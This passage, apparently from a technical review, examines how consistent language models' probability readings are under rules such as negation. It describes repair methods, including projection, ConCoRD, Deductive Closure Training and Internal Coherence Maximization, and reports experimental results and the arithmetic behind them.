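This gives 0.010 for readings of 0.5 and 0.6 but 0.057 for readings of 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The larger value makes sense because a reading of 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 for the statement, while a reading of 0.89 for the statement implies odds of only about 8 to 1. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows that the squared violation (s + n − 1)², which Burns and colleagues used as a training penalty, is another distance of this kind.

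### A test on 480 negation pairs

The most careful published test of Yes/No readings, by Li and colleagues in September 2026, used 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were the PubMedQA research questions described earlier. Each item had three possible labels, and the model answered ten questions about it: whether each label applied, whether each did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which label was right. Across all items, these questions formed 480 negation pairs.

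The two systems were Qwen3.8-27B and Jev. For Qwen, Li and colleagues also collected stated probabilities.

| | Qwen3.8-27B, readings | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute violation | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Mean signed violation | −0.264 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Same-side rate | 41.7% | 11.9% | 6.7% |
| "No" to both | 196 pairs | 10 pairs | 1 pair |
| "Yes" to both | 4 pairs | 47 pairs | 31 pairs |

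The noise floor was 0.006 for Qwen's readings and 0.013 for Jev, so repeat noise explains very little of the inconsistency. The same model's readings and stated probabilities lean in opposite directions, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from how the probability is obtained.

A confident model can look consistent merely because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for small violations. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared Qwen and Jev on the 253 pairs where their readings of the plain statement were within 0.10 of each other. Qwen's mean violation was still 0.257, compared with 0.028 for Jev.

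Hard-to-parse double negatives, such as "the label is not contradiction", don't seem to explain Qwen's larger violations. Its violations were smallest, at 0.105 and 0.114, on the two labels that mean something is false, and excluding those labels raised its average violation to 0.385. Using stated probabilities instead narrowed the gap, but Qwen's violations were still about twice as large as Jev's.

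Li and colleagues could also trace the lean to particular kinds of question, again without labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the readings for "the label is X" must average 1/3 and the readings for the opposite must average 2/3. Qwen's were too low everywhere: by 0.095 for the plain statements, 0.169 for those with "not" and 0.232 for those of the form "the label is either X or Y". Since the last form has no "not" in it, the trouble is mainly with statements that cover two of the three labels, however the question expresses them. (As noted earlier, low answer mass accounts for some of the trouble with "either X or Y".)

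Qwen's mean violation was almost as large when it was confident about the plain statement (0.272, for readings below 0.1 or above 0.9) as when it was unsure (0.296, for readings between 0.3 and 0.7). In many of the confident pairs, Qwen gave a label a probability below 0.1 without giving a high probability to the statement that the label was wrong. Jev's violations did shrink with confidence, from 0.142 to 0.018.

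Jev did worse on rules with more than two alternatives. Its readings for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, because each was slightly too high. Qwen's summed to 0.71. The reading for a label also differed from its probability in the "which label applies" question, by 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen. Rescaling the three readings to sum to 1 left most of this difference, so it is unsafe to combine probabilities from the two kinds of question.

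The experiment's main weakness is that it had no paraphrase control. Qwen's readings for the two wordings of a label's opposite differed by 0.106 on average, so some of the 0.293 may come from sensitivity to wording. The experiment also tested only one language model, with its reasoning off. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

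### How certainty can pass for consistency

Dragonevskiy's first experiment, E-A0, seemed to show that small models were already consistent, but a closer look at the same data suggested otherwise. The experiment covered 600 sets of related statements, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and some about invented things. The relations were negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), plus the "if" statements set aside above. The median violation was below 0.05 for every model, which was the condition Dragonevskiy had set beforehand for ending the project. All the values below are betting profits, so the sum of the probabilities in a negation pair differs from 1 by twice the value shown.

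| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median over the four relations, within one format | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median for negation, Russian yes/no | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median for negation, English true/false | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean for one statement across the two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with a profit above 0.25 across formats | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

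The last two rows compare a statement's reading in the Russian format with its reading in the English one. A profit above 0.25 means the two readings were more than 0.5 apart. This happened for 13.3 per cent of statements with the 7B model, although its median violation within a format was practically zero. The 7B model's median violation varied by subject, with 0.000 on capitals, 0.428 on the heights of mountains and 0.482 on the lengths of rivers. The model had presumably learned less about the mountains and rivers.

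The overall median was low partly because three of the four relations are easy to satisfy. A model that says Yes to everything with certainty is perfectly consistent on paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, and only negation catches it. In a later experiment Dragonevskiy checked how certain the models had been, using

certainty = 1 − H(p) / H(0.5)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a reading. It is 0 for a reading of 0.5 and 1 for a reading of 0 or 1. The 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, and even its 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the relation. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a reading of about 0.95 or 0.05. The 1.5B model was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. At least part of the apparent gain in consistency from 1.5B to 7B was therefore a gain in certainty.

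Invented subjects help test whether that certainty is justified, because a model can't have learned facts about them and should give readings near 0.5. SmolLM3-3B's certainty was 0.34 to 0.48 lower on this scale for invented subjects than for real ones.

The same problem appeared with a larger model on CoherenceBench, which Matta, Naphade and Zou introduced in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. Their longer paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), compares three ways of measuring the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model: stated probabilities, P(True), and the share of 16 sampled answers that agree. On two-step questions, confidence in the full answer should equal the product of the confidences in the two steps. P(True) missed by 0.268. The stated probabilities missed by only 0.060, because nearly all of them were close to 1, and so were their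 products.

Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, at most one of which could be right. The total should be 1, but it was off by an average of 4.1 for P(True) and 5.1 for stated probabilities. This excess certainty fits the earlier finding that tuned models affirm almost any answer they are shown.

Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.596. But in 31 per cent of the two-step questions, agreement was lower after the model was given the answer to the first step, even though having that answer can only make the question easier. Sampling noise probably produced some of these cases, because an agreement rate from 16 samples has a standard error of up to 0.125.

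A good test therefore mixes rules that different trivial answers break. A model that says Yes to everything breaks the negation rule, because it accepts both a statement and its negation. Giving everything 0.5 satisfies that rule, but the probabilities of three alternatives then add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Li and colleagues point out that a model could still pass their whole test by always giving 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its opposite, whatever the item, so every report of violations should include a measure of how informative the readings are, such as their AUROC on a small labelled set.

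### Tests on stated probabilities

The remaining experiments used stated probabilities. Qwen's readings and stated probabilities leaned in opposite directions, so the sizes of the violations in these experiments don't carry over to readings.

Imel and Qi studied simulations in which language models play people who exchange opinions. Each simulated person states the probability that a claim is true, sees the neighbours' numbers and answers again. On 2,304 situations taken from one such simulation, the probabilities that Qwen3 4B stated for a claim and its opposite summed to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, the sum differed from 1 by 0.326 on average (the mean absolute violation) and exceeded 1 by 0.187 on average (the mean signed violation). Among the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the mean absolute violation was 0.287, but the mean signed violation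 was only 0.025 because sums above and below 1 mostly cancelled out.

These violations can also affect later rounds of a simulation. Imel and Qi started pairs of simulations from mirror-image positions, one worded in terms of the claim and the other in terms of its opposite. Consistent answers would have kept each pair mirrored, but after five rounds the pairs no longer mirrored each other for any of the three models.

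Andrews and Sarkar measured the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies in models' forecasts of the next day's stock return. They used 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 overlapping events for each. Average profits for 15 models ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Linking events across two stocks or several days raised the profit, as did adding irrelevant remarks, in some cases tenfold. Mentioning a phone battery at 70 per cent made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent had one of the largest effects. Random variation explained little of the inconsistency, because 95 per cent of this model's answers were the same in all five runs.

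Newer models do well on the simplest rules of probability. Potash gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short sets of records and asked about something the records didn't state directly, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. For every model, the probabilities of the possible answers typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models had more trouble with the law of total probability.

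In one of these questions, a newspaper with a track record reports on whether a factory will close. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The correct probability that the factory will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared each model's direct answer for the overall probability with the total computed from its other answers. The residual is the difference between these two values in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

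The average size of the residual was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than 2 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it was 0.37. All seven models were nearly consistent when the prompt gave every probability and the problem was a simple calculation. The largest residuals came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words.

Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate noise due to wording from inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, but subtracting the wording noise left 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's residual much more than Gemini's.

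### Whether larger violations go with larger errors

If violations predicted errors, they could replace some of the labels. The two are related across models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between a model's average profit and its Brier score, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of consistency check to compare forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. With all the checks combined, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For single checks, the correlation varied widely. On questions from prediction markets, it reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for the negation check. On questions written from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36, which means forecasters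 with larger violations tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did nothing for accuracy.

Potash found that within each of the seven models, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, so the residual can help someone decide which answers to check. The Spearman rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Where the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was below 0.1.

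Part of this connection is arithmetic. Write d for the direct answer, t for the total computed from the other answers and c for the correct value, all in log-odds. Then

|d − t| ≤ |d − c| + |t − c|

The left side is the size of the residual, and the right side is the sum of the sizes of the two errors. A residual of 1.0 therefore means the errors add up to at least 1.0, whatever the model knows. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the size of the residual and the size of the direct answer's error would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.46, even if violations revealed nothing about which questions were hard. Potash's statistic is slightly different, but it is similar enough to suggest that arithmetic could account for much of the result.

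The same inequality applies to negation pairs. Suppose the reading is 0.11 for a statement and 0.42 for its negation, a violation of 0.47 because the two should sum to 1. If the statement is true, the errors are 0.89 and 0.42, which total 1.31. If it is false, they are 0.11 and 0.58, which total 0.69. Both totals exceed the violation.

So a large violation is a good reason to check an answer, even if the connection is entirely arithmetic. A small violation doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, since both may be wrong in the same direction. A large violation also doesn't show which answer to keep. Where Gemini's residuals were above 0.5, its direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for the totals. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers were better, with an average error of 0.89, compared with 1.41 for the totals.

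## Choosing the most consistent set of answers and training on it

The simplest way to fix two contradictory readings is to adjust both until they agree. For a larger group of statements, a program can search for the set of true and false labels that best fits all the readings. Those labels can then replace the readings or be used for training.

### Repairing one pair

Qwen3.8-27B's average reading is 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for its negation. A probability of 0.42 for the negation implies 0.58 for the statement, so there are two estimates of the statement's probability, 0.11 and 0.58. Averaging them gives 0.345 for the statement, and therefore 0.655 for the negation.

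Averaging the gaps between the Yes and No logits gives a different answer. The gap is −2.09 for a probability of 0.11 and 0.32 for 0.58. The average gap is −0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29.

Averaging logits gives more weight to the more extreme estimate. With estimates of 0.001 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.25, while averaging the logit gaps gives a probability of 0.03. The extra weight helps only if extreme readings are more reliable, which they often aren't in tuned models, so averaging probabilities is safer for uncorrected readings. But if a bias toward Yes adds the same amount to every gap, averaging logits cancels it exactly.

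Averaging can help even when the readings for a statement and its negation are both too low. Qwen's readings were too low by 0.095 on plain statements and by 0.169 on those with "not". A reading that is too low for the negation implies a probability that is too high for the statement, so the two errors partly cancel. Averaging the probabilities would have left the readings for the plain statements only 0.037 too high.

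### Why the repair lowers the Brier score

Averaging the probabilities in a pair is a case of projection, which replaces the readings with the nearest consistent ones. "Nearest" means that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. Suppose a statement has a reading of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The nearest consistent readings are 0.6 and 0.4, and they have a lower total Brier score whether or not the statement is true:

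| | Sum of squared errors before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| Statement is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The sum falls by 0.02 in both cases. To see why, plot the pair as a point, with the statement's reading on one axis and the negation's on the other. The truth is either the corner (1, 0) or the corner (0, 1), and the consistent readings form the line between them. The sum of squared errors is the squared distance from the point to the true corner. The shortest route to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

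old squared distance = new squared distance + squared length of the move

This holds for both corners. Here each reading moves by 0.1, so the squared length of the move is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

With more statements, each corner is a combination of true and false that logic allows, and the consistent readings fill the shape between the corners. The angle can then be wider than a right angle, which makes the gain larger. Suppose the reading is 0.95 for "Vermeer painted it" and 0.55 for "A Dutch artist painted it". The nearest consistent readings are 0.75 for both. The sum of squared errors falls by 0.08 if both statements are true or both are false, and by 0.48 if the painter was another Dutch artist.

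For any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set gets a better total score whatever the truth is, and no set beats a consistent one in this way. De Finetti discovered this for squared errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

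The nearest consistent readings depend on the scoring rule. For the logarithmic score, we find them by flipping the sign of the negation's logit and averaging it with the statement's logit. If the readings are 0.11 for a statement and 0.42 for its negation, this lowers the total logarithmic penalty by 0.29 whether or not the statement is true. Paleka and colleagues measured violations by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from them, which here is also 0.29.

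The guaranteed gain is small unless the violation is large. For a negation pair, Imel and Qi show that the average Brier score of the two readings falls by a quarter of the squared violation. This implies an average drop of at least 0.021 for Qwen, whose mean violation is 0.293, and at least 0.001 for Jev, whose mean violation is 0.064.

Enforcing every rule of probability may take too much computation for large groups of statements. Dragonevskiy shows that the guarantee for the Brier score still holds if the projection enforces only some of the rules, because the true combination satisfies those rules too.

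### When a repair makes answers worse

Dragonevskiy also tried projection on 412 statements about real things, using readings from Qwen2.5 1.5B without further training. Accuracy on negation pairs rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent. On pairs of paraphrases it fell by 3.3 points from 50 per cent, although with so few statements the drop could be due to chance.

Accuracy can fall without contradicting the theorem, because it isn't a proper score and depends only on which side of 0.5 each reading is. Suppose a true statement has a reading of 0.55 in one wording and 0.05 in another. Averaging moves both to 0.30, which lowers the sum of squared errors from 1.105 to 0.98 but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

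When two readings point to opposite answers, averaging their probabilities gives the answer of the one further from 0.5. Accuracy therefore improves only if the more extreme reading is usually right. In Dragonevskiy's test, this was true of the negation pairs but not of the paraphrases, where the model's accuracy was near chance before averaging.

Imel and Qi also tried averaging in their opinion simulations, where the repaired probabilities became the input to the next round. When the evidence was visible, averaging lowered the mean final Brier score across the two wordings for all three models. But it beat the better of the two original wordings only for Gemma 3 4B.

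The theorem covers the total squared error for both readings, so the averaged answers can still be less accurate than those from the better wording. In the earlier example, if the statement is true, averaging raises its squared error from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowers the negation's from 0.25 to 0.16. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two wordings had Brier scores of 0.071 and 0.345, so averaging mixed good answers with bad ones. The theorem also compares only the original and repaired answers to the same questions. In a simulation, repaired answers change the model's input in the next round, and the guarantee doesn't extend to its new answers.

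Averaging requires running the model twice for each answer. An alternative that takes less compute is to add a reminder to the prompt that the two outcomes are complementary. The reminder improved the average score of Qwen3 4B and Llama but made Gemma's worse. With a few dozen labelled pairs, you can compare each wording with averaging and use whichever has the lowest Brier score.

### Searching for the best true and false labels

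Training data often needs definite labels, so a probability such as 0.345 isn't enough. One way to get labels is to score each combination of true and false labels, discard the combinations that break a rule, and keep the one with the highest score. A combination's score is the product of the probability of each statement it labels true and one minus the probability of each statement it labels false.

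*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers Yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but No when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Suppose that all birds have feet, and that the model's probabilities are 0.95 for "A sparrow is a bird" and 0.35 for "A sparrow has feet".

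| Is a bird | Has feet | Score | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.333 | yes |
| true | false | 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.618 | no |
| false | true | 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.018 | yes |
| false | false | 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.033 | yes |

The best allowed combination labels both statements true, so the search changes the answer about feet. It keeps the answer about being a bird because changing that one would incur a much larger penalty.

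Mitchell and colleagues built a system called ConCoRD on this principle. Earlier work used hand-collected rules, but ConCoRD uses a second model, trained to predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If that model gives a relation probability r, ConCoRD multiplies the score of any combination that breaks the relation by 1 − r instead of ruling the combination out. With r = 0.9, the score for a bird without feet falls from 0.618 to 0.062, and the search corrects the error. With r = 0.4, it falls only to 0.371, which is still above 0.333, so the contradiction remains. A standard solver for logical constraints finds the best combination without listing every one.

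The test used 12,636 facts about 85 entities, mostly kinds of animals and plants. Because most of the right answers were No, Mitchell and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of Yes answers that were right with the share of true facts that got a Yes. For the larger of two question-answering models, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.855 to 0.931, and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 0.871 to 0.947. Hand-collected rules gave a lower F1 of 0.905. ConCoRD needs some labels to tune two settings that control how much it relies on the relations, and the team used 1,072 other facts for this.

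Miscalibration affects the search differently from other uses of the readings. With strict rules, correcting every reading with the same temperature doesn't change which combination of answers scores highest, because it divides the log of the ratio between any two scores by the same number. A lean toward Yes can change which scores highest, because it favours combinations that label more statements true, so it is worth removing before the search.

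Multiplying the readings also treats each one as separate evidence. Suppose a statement has a reading of 0.9, and six statements that follow from it each have a reading of 0.4. Labeling all seven true gives a score of 0.9 × 0.4⁶, or 0.0037, and labeling them all false gives 0.1 × 0.6⁶, or 0.0047. The search therefore rejects the original statement, even if the other six mean nearly the same thing and have low readings for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues noticed this problem and reduced it by giving extra credit to combinations in which a statement and its implication are both true.

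### Deductive Closure Training

ConCoRD repairs answers but leaves the model unchanged. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, train the model on the repaired answers, which it produces without a second model:

1. Start with a set of seed statements. These can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
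2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it. As an optional check, ask the model whether each relation really holds, and drop the statements that fail.
3. Read the probability that each statement is true from the logits for "true" and "false", with a few labelled examples in the prompt.
4. Score the combinations of true and false as in the sparrow example. If the seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. If the seed is false, the other statements can be either.
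5. Fine-tune the model on the statements that the best combination makes true. For a fact-checking task, the false statements are also useful as examples with the answer "False".

Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", with a reading of 0.6. The model writes an implied statement, "The UK is the birthplace of country music", which it gives 0.3, and a contradiction, "Country music began in the American South", which it gives 0.9. If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradiction false, which scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the best combination has the implied statement false and the contradiction true, which scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The seed is therefore labeled false, although its reading was above 0.5.

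Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. In these runs the seeds came from the model itself:

| Method | Statements used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with four labelled examples | none | 71.7% |
| Training on the seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
| Adding implied and contradicting statements, no consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
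| Full method | 586 | 83.5% |
| Full method with the optional check | 313 | 83.7% |

The consistency step added 6 points, from 77.5 to 83.5 per cent. But training on the seeds alone reached 80.0 per cent, which was most of the improvement over prompting and not significantly below the full method. So part of the gain came from training the model on its own more confident claims, without using any logical relations between statements.

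Training also did better than using the repaired answers directly. When the method had access to the test claims but not their labels, searching for consistent answers gave 77.7 per cent accuracy, and fine-tuning on the results of a similar search gave 85.5 per cent. On 250 pairs of similar claims of which only one was true, training reduced the share of pairs where the model accepted both claims from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent, and raised the share where it judged both correctly from 36.8 to 49.6 per cent.

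If the seeds are new facts, Deductive Closure Training fixes them as true and also trains the model on their consequences. This partly solves a known problem in which a model trained on the name of a celebrity's parent can't name that parent's child. The model answered 2.2 per cent of such reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3 per cent after Deductive Closure Training. The method works equally well for false seeds, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make a model's misinformation more consistent.

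Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own text, in a simplified version of the method, if most seeds are right and a correct seed helps the model answer related questions. For example, suppose at least 80 per cent of the seeds are right, and the model currently answers some related question correctly with probability 0.5. If a correct seed in the prompt raises this probability above 0.625, then more than 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 of the generated answers are right, even if wrong seeds never lead to a right answer. Training on the generated answers therefore raises the probability above 0.5. The argument fails when most seeds are wrong, as may well happen with a popular misconception.

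Definite labels give a barely accepted statement as much weight as a strongly supported one. Akyürek and colleagues suggest computing a probability for each statement instead. This is the total score of the allowed combinations in which the statement is true, divided by the total score of all allowed combinations. In the sparrow example, this gives 0.87 for being a bird and 0.92 for having feet. These probabilities are consistent, but they may be overconfident because the calculation again treats the readings as separate evidence. For the pair with readings of 0.11 and 0.42, it gives 0.15, which is more extreme than the 0.345 and 0.29 from averaging.

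### Internal Coherence Maximization

Deductive Closure Training reads each statement separately and needs logical relations to connect them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a way to connect statements that have no logical relation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), puts labelled examples into the prompt and measures how well they predict the label of another example. A good set of labels is one in which each label is easy to predict from the rest. The score is

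U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and is usually 50. The logical rules are simple. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. (Anyone copying the method should subtract the contradictory pairs. As the paper defines the term, it counts the consistent ones.)

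The search builds up the labels one at a time, starting from a pretrained model without chat tuning:

1. Give random labels to eight examples.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical relation to examples that already have labels. Sometimes pick one that has a label, so that the search can correct it.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt, read the probabilities of "True" and "False" for this one, and choose the more likely label.
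4. If this creates a contradiction, try every allowed pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly falls.

The small chance of accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The proposed label in step 3 and the log-probabilities in the score both come from the model's logits, so the method needs no other information about which labels are right.

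Step 4 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With α = 50 and each contradictory pair counted in both orders, removing a contradiction improves the score only as much as raising the sum of log-probabilities by 0.04, which is the effect of raising one label's probability from 0.865 to 0.90. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score without step 4 left many contradictions.

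They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for maths and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The table shows accuracy on new examples after training on labels from different sources. The last column is for the classifier that Burns and colleagues trained on a model's internal activations.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Activation classifier |
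|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the benchmark's correct labels. On the third, it did better than training on labels from paid annotators. Without any examples in the prompt, the same pretrained models scored between 48 and 60 per cent, which is close to guessing.

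Wen and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompting with these labels gave worse results than prompting with ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's existing concept of the task and so interfere less with its predictions than random mistakes do. ICM's mistakes could also be harder to notice because they follow a pattern.

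The logical rules mattered much less than the predictions. Removing the rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On the comparison of replies, however, the search without rules almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. This kind of collapse is also a risk for methods that train directly on a penalty for inconsistency.

ICM can also produce training data for larger models. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

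ICM can find only a concept that the pretrained model has already learned. Wen and colleagues tested this by counting poems that mention the sun as better, without giving the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing indicated that "better" meant mentioning the sun.

The compute ICM needs also limits its use. It took two to four steps per label on average, and computing the full score requires a separate reading for every label. All the labelled examples must also fit in the prompt, so for longer texts Wen and colleagues used a version that divides the examples into groups and labels each group with a model fine-tuned on the others. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with the highest probability and changes the others to fit.

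### Cheaper labels and harder data

Much of ICM's benefit doesn't require its search. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a simpler method closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. With repeated fine-tuning, it closed 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. These results came from using about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels had a clearer advantage, probably because training on that much data adds something new to the model instead of just bringing out what it had already learned.

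One way to get labels with little compute is to have the model label all the examples, then repeatedly put some of those labels in the prompt and have it label the examples again. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several other methods on data designed to mislead them. In one test, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from the repeated procedure matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the truth. Labels that follow political leaning can be just as easy to predict from one another as labels that follow truth, so a high consistency score wouldn't reveal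 the problem.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. When 99 per cent of the training examples were safe computer commands and 1 per cent were malicious, no method trained without labels got an AUROC above 0.75 at telling them apart. A classifier trained on simple labelled statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version. Before using unlabelled data from a real source, it is therefore worth labelling a small sample to check the balance of true and false and what the model's labels track.

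### Why predictable labels might be right

In January 2026, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its probability under the pretrained model:

coherence = sum of log₂ P(answer | the answers before it)

This kind of consistency differs from consistency with the rules of probability because it depends on which answers the model assigns high probability. Without its minus sign, the score is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. If each of 2,560 labels has probability 0.9 given the earlier ones, the set takes 389 bits, compared with 2,560 bits if each has probability 0.5.

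Preferring answers that take fewer bits is a form of regularization, which means penalizing complicated solutions so that a method doesn't just memorize its training labels. The penalty pulls the answers toward patterns that the pretrained model already expects. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a set of answers takes B bits, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy differs from its accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled questions by at most

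√[(2B + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

They also prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model that most closely matches the source of the right answers. They expect this to be the pretrained model in practice.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 389 bits, 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies could differ by 63 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 39,000 labels, far more than the number of answers. The theorem also requires labels, which ICM doesn't use. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture when methods without labels reach the same result. The theory therefore plausibly explains ICM's success but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a new dataset, especially one where the pretrained model has learned a common mistake.

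ICM's score also differs from coherence because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones, so two labels can support each other circularly. Suppose two unusual answers each make the other certain, but the model gives the pair a probability of only 0.01. Their ICM score is 0, the best possible, while their coherence is −6.6 bits. A search could also settle on labels with True and False swapped, since these may predict one another too. This didn't happen when Wen and colleagues deliberately started the search on TruthfulQA with wrong labels. Accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early mistakes.

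Qiu and colleagues propose a simpler search that maximizes coherence directly. It repeatedly picks a question and samples a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Strongly favouring the most likely answer speeds up the search, but can trap it in a narrow set of answers before it has tried enough alternatives. Qiu and colleagues therefore keep some randomness and stop the search early.

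## Training a model with a penalty for inconsistent readings

Deductive Closure Training and ICM choose labels, then train the model on them. You can also train on the violation directly, because a reading changes smoothly with the logits, which change smoothly with the model's weights.

### How the penalty changes the weights

For a negation pair, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the statement and on its negation, in separate prompts.
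2. Compute the two readings, s and n, from the Yes and No logits.
3. Compute the penalty, (s + n − 1)², which is the squared violation.
4. Calculate how a small change in each weight would change the penalty, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Standard software handles step 4, but working out its first part by hand shows which reading will move. Each reading is the sigmoid of a gap, Y − N, and the slope of the sigmoid at a reading of s is s(1 − s). The chain rule then gives

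gradient for the statement's gap = 2(s + n − 1) × s(1 − s)

gradient for the negation's gap = 2(s + n − 1) × n(1 − n)

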